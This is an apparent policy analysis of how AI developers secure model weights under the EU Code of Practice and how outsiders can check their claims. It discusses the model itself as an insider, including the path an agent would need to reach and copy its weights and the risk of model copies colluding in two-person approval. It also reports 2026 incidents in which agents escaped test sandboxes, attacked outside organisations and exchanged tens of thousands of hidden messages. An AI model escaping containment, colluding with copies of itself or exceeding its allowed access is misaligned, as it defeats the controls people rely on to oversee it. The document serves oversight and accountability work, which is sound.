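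Measure 6.1 of the Code probably does not permit a Security Goal with this exclusion. The measure sets no minimum strength for insiders, so a signatory could argue that it may plan for only the weaker ones. But Anthropic's exclusion is based on access, which is what makes someone an insider under the Code. Samwald and colleagues give senior managers and senior researchers as examples of insider threats, and many of them could presumably request access to systems that process weights. Objective 4.4(1) also calls for background checks on people who have or might obtain access to the weights, many of whom would fall within Anthropic's exclusion. It would make little sense to require checks on these people but let signatories exclude them from the Security Goal.

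The Code also makes no exception for insiders who work for a state. Ding's case shows why a company would struggle to apply one. The judge found insufficient evidence to prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was uploading the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors could not prove this in an 11-day trial, so a security team is unlikely to know it while an employee is still copying files.

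All of this applies to the ASL-3 standard, which may not be the Security Goal that Anthropic has given the AI Office. Anthropic introduced the exclusion two months before the Commission published the Code and may have set a broader goal since.

Anthropic's later policies do not resolve this. In version 2.2, the company promised to keep improving protections against insiders in preparation for higher security levels. With version 3.0, in February 2026, it reported that it had been working to improve its ASL-3 safeguards since activating them, but it did not specify which insiders they should now stop. Its published notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 do not mention insiders. Anthropic's advice to the industry covers insiders with full access once models can automate AI research, but the company has not promised to stop them itself.

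### The model as an insider

The Code also counts an AI model with access to sensitive resources as a possible insider. A model cannot normally read its own weights, which are files that a server program loads to run it. When a model works as an agent, it writes commands and other software carries them out. To copy itself, the agent would have to get from where its commands run to where the weights are stored, and then move the files out.

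Objective 4.4(3) lists sandboxes as the means of reducing this risk. A virtual machine, for instance, behaves like a separate computer with only the files and connections its operators provide. Agents are useful partly because they can search the web, install software and work on real systems, but each of these abilities requires an opening in the sandbox. More openings make it more likely that someone will misconfigure one.

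Developers had made few specific promises about insider threats, including the model itself. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 version of the company's policy, criticized the policy for saying nothing about self-exfiltration beyond a brief note that autonomous replication might need attention. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, having committed to write one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It has not yet carried out its plan to run models in isolated environments.

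According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI lists safety training and system prompts as measures against loss of control. These measures influence a model's behavior but do not restrict what it can do if they fail, so they are no substitute for a sandbox.

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that they were not supposed to touch:

- Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.
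- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, some of them as early as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

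None of the published accounts of these incidents describes a model copying its own weights or an outsider obtaining them, so the incidents do not show that either company failed to protect its weights from its models. Even if an agent can get from a test environment to the internet, the barrier between that environment and the weight storage may be much stronger.

These incidents show that a sandbox alone is weak evidence that a developer has met objective 4.4(3). Both companies ran agents in environments meant to confine them, but the agents still reached other organisations' systems. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. This offers developers little reassurance, because a sandbox has to contain the model whatever it is trying to achieve.

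The response to the Hugging Face attack was also slow. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI probably watches its weight storage more closely than its test environments, but an assessor should still ask how quickly the company would notice an agent trying to reach the weights.

METR also found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This matters for two-person approval, which assumes that two people are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model might well be, so the rule would add little protection if one copy could request access and another could approve it. Anthropic describes its second approver only as a "second party", and it already uses Claude to help review routine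 code changes. A stronger statement would require the second approver to be human.

The Code has a similar gap in how it tests insider protections. Objective 4.5(4) covers all protections against insiders, including models, but the measure listed for it tests only people. A company could run regular integrity tests on its staff without ever checking whether its sandboxes work. To meet the objective, it would also need to stage escape attempts with its own models, in an environment where a successful escape would do no harm.

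Both companies responded to the incidents mainly by stopping risky work. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training in August and announced work on monitoring and containment. After the September incident, it stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

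A pause removes the danger only while it lasts, so the assessment under objective 4.4(3) depends mainly on what changed before the agents started running again. OpenAI's August phrase, "containment safeguards", is vague under the tests for grading statements. To be graded "met in words", OpenAI would have to state which models and environments the new controls cover, what separates the agents from the weights, and when these measures took effect.

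## How outsiders can check what developers claim

A security statement graded "met in words" is still only the company's own claim. Outsiders can check it only with evidence from someone else, or with a statement that the company could be punished for getting wrong. The AI Office can see far more of this evidence than customers can, and customers see more than the public.

### Who sees what

Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, developers give the AI Office an almost unredacted Model Report and must send each confirmed update within five business days. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act apply to these documents, so anyone who asks the AI Office for a company's security description will probably be refused.

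Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each signatory is the first to judge what is necessary, and it could argue that describing its encryption to the public makes nobody safer. If it does publish a summary of a Model Report, however, the Code requires a high-level description of the security measures. A signatory that leaves security out of its summary therefore falls short of the Code, even though it might have complied by publishing no summary.

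The Code doesn't prescribe a title for these summaries, so an assessor has to work out which document serves as one. The clearest candidate is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the Code. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan. The nearest equivalents for OpenAI and Google are their safety frameworks and system cards, but both frameworks describe few specific security controls.

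The same promise may appear in both this compliance framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. If so, an assessor should quote the compliance framework, because California law prohibits materially false statements about how a large developer implements it.

### Outside reviews, staged attacks and bug bounties

Appendix 4.5 requires signatories to obtain assurance that their security meets the Security Goal. It has six objectives besides integrity tests on staff. Anthropic's statements on four of these six are graded below.

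| No. | Objective, in brief | Nearest statement | Date | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5(1) | Independent external validation | A security standard that calls for audits | May 2025 | Vague | The auditor, the date and the findings |
| 4.5(2) | Validate access controls and find gaps | A plan for staged attacks | October 2024 | Vague | Whether the attacks took place |
| 4.5(6) | Detect suspicious activity | Detection software against "less sophisticated malware" | May 2025 | Partly met | Whether it covers all networks and devices |
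| 4.5(7) | Respond promptly and effectively | The same standard, which calls for effective monitoring | May 2025 | Vague | A response team, its hours and its response times |

The Future of Life Institute describes the measures in Anthropic's standard as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. An assessor can check the other two objectives, on bug bounties and reporting channels, without relying on a company's policy documents, because both work only if outsiders can find them.

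OpenAI has been more specific about staged attacks. It wrote in March 2025 that the security firm SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI named the tester and the systems, so the statement partly meets objective 4.5(2). OpenAI did not specify whether the testers tried to reach model weights or enter buildings, although the objective also covers physical access.

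A single failed test attack is weak evidence that a developer's model weights are secure. Suppose a team as strong as the Code's ten professionals would obtain the weights in 30 per cent of attempts. One staged attack would still fail 70 per cent of the time, and three independent attacks would all fail about a third of the time. It would take nine attacks to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5 per cent. Few companies would pay for nine such attacks, so outsiders can usually learn more from what the testers found and how quickly the company noticed them than from whether they got the weights.

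The Code's glossary defines an independent external party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A testing firm that accepts a fee can presumably still qualify, but one that earns half its income from a single developer would struggle to show that it is independent of that developer. Signatories must give the AI Office reports of outside reviews only if those reports are available, so a company that receives its testers' findings only in a meeting has no report to submit.

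Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to look for flaws. The Code's listed measure covers only public-facing systems, though, and a well-run company keeps its weights elsewhere. Such a bounty can therefore show only that the company tests its outer defences. An assessor should check which systems a programme covers, because some AI bounties are unrelated to weight security. Anthropic, for example, has paid researchers to find jailbreaks.

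### What certificates prove

Companies often cite ISO 27001 or SOC 2 when asked about security. For ISO 27001, an accredited body checks that a company has a working system for managing information security. The company defines which parts of its business the certificate covers. For SOC 2, an accounting firm reports on controls that the company has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

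Both schemes exist mainly to reassure customers about their data. A company could certify the service its customers use and leave out the research cluster where it trains new models, even though both store weights. Neither scheme specifies what kind of attacker the security has to stop, so a certificate cannot show that a company meets the Code's Security Goal. It can help show that the company meets more routine objectives, such as login controls, software updates and background checks, if it covers the right systems.

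A SOC 2 Type 2 report is the more useful of the two because the auditor lists exceptions, the cases where a control failed. But an auditor can miss failures. If 5 per cent of a company's access changes lacked approval and the auditor sampled 25 of them, the auditor would have a 28 per cent chance of finding none. Companies usually share the full report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a journalist normally sees only a badge on a website. A large customer can ask about the sample and the exceptions.

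### Scorecards

The best-known public ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. It converts letter grades to numbers on the American scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts gave the grades, based on public data and information from the companies.

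eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic (a C+), 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

The grades are an even weaker measure of weight security, which is not one of the six domains. Suppose it were one of the four indicators under "safety frameworks", with every indicator and domain weighted equally. A company that improved its security from an F to an A would raise its domain grade by 1.0 but its overall score by only 0.17, less than half the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall scores. A company could therefore rank well even if its weights were poorly protected.

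Developers also score higher on the index for disclosing more, since ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. NDTV reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so their scores may partly reflect their failure to respond. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its open models. For weight security, this objection is reasonable where Mistral has already published the weights, because it has no reason to guard them, but it does not apply to any models whose weights Mistral keeps private.

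The institute's separate November 2025 comparison is more useful here because it sets company documents beside the text of Commitment 6. But it puts safety and security measures in the same row, and most of OpenAI's entry describes refusals, misuse filters and action against users' accounts, which do not protect weights from theft. It also does not go through the 25 objectives. For older statements, the excerpts that Stelling and colleagues collected from more than a dozen companies' documents are useful, though Stelling and colleagues did not assess legal compliance.

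SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. These scores measure the maturity of published risk management, so they are not comparable with the floor and ceiling for the 25 objectives. They also predate the final Code's first year and were issued before developers rewrote several frameworks.

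Scorecards are better at tracking promises over time. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. An assessor can check such a finding by comparing two versions of a document, but can't check a claim about encryption that way.

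### Incident reports

Measure 9.3 sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a theft of weights. The five days start once there is a reasonable suspicion of a breach. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights on 1 March and the company notices on 15 March. The initial report is due by 20 March and must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response, but the analysis of root causes can come later. Until the company resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 10 April, the final report is due by 9 June.

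The Code counts access as exfiltration, so a signatory would also have to report an intruder who opened the files but copied nothing. If the company stopped the intruder just before they reached the storage, the incident would probably count as a near miss. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, and the AI Office may learn of them only as part of a pattern described in another report.

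The incident reports are not public, and they depend on the company noticing the breach. In November 2026, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. But she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

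Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by its models when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer's claim that it has had no incidents is therefore only as reliable as its search for them, so an outsider should ask which logs the developer reviewed and for what period.

### Whistleblowers

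Employees can reveal that a security control is documented but not used, which certificates and incident reports often fail to show. Their accounts are most useful for checking specific claims. For example, if a company says that two people approve every copy of the weights, an engineer who has copied them without anyone else's approval can contradict it.

Measure 8.3 of the Code calls for a healthy risk culture and gives examples, such as telling staff every year about the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues present these as indicators, so a signatory might omit one and still claim to comply. The EU's whistleblower directive applies separately. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched tools for whistleblowers and complaints.

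An engineer who publishes a description of an unrepaired weakness could help a thief find it. If the engineer reports it to the AI Office instead, the office can ask the company about it confidentially, but outsiders may never learn of the report. They can still check whether a company's policy names the authorities staff may report to and whether its confidentiality agreements make an exception for such reports.

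### What the Commission can compel

Mätzler dates the Commission's first requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that these requests were mainly about how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The requests also covered cybersecurity, the protection of physical infrastructure, outside evaluators' access to models and what companies do with security recommendations from outsiders. She said not every developer had received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. In November, however, Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quoted her as saying the questions had gone to all the main AI companies. An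 outsider therefore cannot assume that a particular developer has had to answer them.

Later steps focused on the summer's incidents:

- On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, along with several Chinese companies that she did not identify.
- On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that these concern the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and what the companies changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices.
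- By 9 November, all the companies had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias.

Companies' answers to the Commission's requests are confidential, but they are probably better evidence than anything on a company's website, because a company can be fined for a false answer. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply to a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine it for failing to answer. Fines for breaking the rules can reach EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million.

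The Commission can also run its own evaluations of a model. These can help show whether the model could help to build a weapon, but they would show little about who can enter a server room. To check weight security, the Commission depends mainly on documents and answers from the company. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and several researchers argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Their examples are computing power and test results, but the argument applies at least as strongly to security, which outsiders cannot test through a public interface.

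Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing before a model reaches the market, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The same question would arise if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model. A signatory would find it harder than a non-signatory to argue that the Act doesn't cover such a theft, because it has accepted that the model's lifecycle includes development. Hardwareluxx reports no finding of a breach and no sanction so far.

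### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their published frameworks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The law therefore gives specific security statements some legal force, although vague ones would be hard to prove false. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

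SB 53 is weaker on reporting thefts. It counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company whose weights are stolen might not have to report it under that provision. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. This is closer to the EU Code and better suited to weight theft, because the harm may come months later, when it is too late to warn anyone.

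New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Illinois plans to require audits from 2028. Those audits' value for checking weight security will depend on whether auditors may test the security controls or only compare a company's records with its policy.

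### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see internal systems that outside testers never reach, and could notice when the company departs from its own policies. But evaluators hired to study what models can do may have no authority to inspect how encryption keys are stored. Their work would provide evidence about weight security only if their remit includes security and they may publish their findings without the company's approval.

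On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord matters most for Meta, which has not signed the Code and so has made none of its commitments on outside security reviews. Both September pledges count as promises and do not raise any company's grade until an auditor publishes something about weight protection.

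### Does disclosure help attackers?

Developers' main argument for publishing so little is that details of their defences would help thieves. This is clearly right for some details, such as which product stores the encryption keys. Similarly, a thief who knew how much outgoing traffic triggers an alert could copy the weights slowly enough to avoid it.

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have long followed this principle. It works for encryption because the owner can quickly replace a key. A company cannot replace a data centre's layout or its guards' routines nearly so fast, so the principle is a good reason to publish the strength of the encryption but not the floor plan.

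Secrecy also hides bad security, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose it serves. The facts an assessor needs most are often of little use to a thief, however. Compare these two invented statements:

- "Our key server runs version 4.2 of a named product in our Oregon data centre and alerts staff after 40 failed requests."
- "Between 1 March and 30 April 2026, an independent firm that we name here tested whether an OC3 attacker could copy our unpublished weights from any site, including our partners' sites. It had employee credentials. It did not obtain a copy, but it found two serious weaknesses, which we repaired and it retested by 30 June."

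Publishing the design of a developer's security would help an attacker, and an assessor would learn almost nothing from it about whether the security is good enough. A developer can instead publish an attestation, a signed statement of what someone checked, which gives the security level, scope, date and assessor without revealing the design. For example, a thief reading it might learn that a strong team failed to break in and that two weaknesses have been fixed.

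Attestations can also help thieves choose between companies with equally good models, if one admits that it has tested its defences only against OC2 attackers. But thieves may already be able to get similar information. Google publishes SL2+ as its recommended level for several risks, and a group that can spend months on an operation could learn a good deal by probing. A company that fails a test could tell the AI Office at once and publish the result after fixing the weakness. The delay should have a fixed limit, because otherwise the company might never finish the repair.

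Selective publication is harder to deal with. A company could commission three tests and publish only the one it passed. To prevent this, it could announce each test before it begins, with the assessor's name and a date for the result, so that outsiders would have reason to question a missing result. It could also let the assessor publish the conclusion directly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful precedent. Within weeks, it gave the number of agents and messages involved in a serious failure at OpenAI.

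SB 53 has a sensible rule for details that must stay secret. A developer may redact its published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic redacted caveats in its August 2026 Risk Report. Naming the affected controls might have helped an attacker, but Anthropic could probably have safely stated whether the caveats concerned new data centres, old devices or unfinished work, which would have given an assessor much more information.

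### Questions to put to a developer

A company can answer these questions without revealing how its defences work. If it refuses, an assessor should record the refusal, its date and the reason given, though a refusal is not proof of a weakness.

| Question | An answer that would count as evidence | An answer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers should your security stop, and is this the goal you gave the AI Office? | A description of outsiders and insiders by resources and access, with confirmation that the Model Report contains the same goal | "Sophisticated threats" |
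| Who last tested whether they could take your weights? | The firm, the dates, the systems, the access it had and the result, preferably in the firm's own words | "We test regularly" |
| Do your certificates cover every system that holds weights? | The scope statement, the excluded systems and any exceptions the auditor found | A certificate without its scope |
| Do you have a register of all copies, including those on partners' machines? | Confirmation of its scope, the date of the last search for unregistered copies and the number found | "We control access to our weights" |
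| How long did you take to notice the last real or staged intrusion? | A figure in hours or days, with the date and type of intrusion | "We monitor around the clock" |
| How many breaches involving weights did you report to authorities in the past year? | A number, even if it is zero, with the period and the logs searched | "We comply with all reporting duties" |
| May staff report a security failure to the AI Office? | A published policy that says so and an exception in confidentiality agreements | "We encourage an open culture" |
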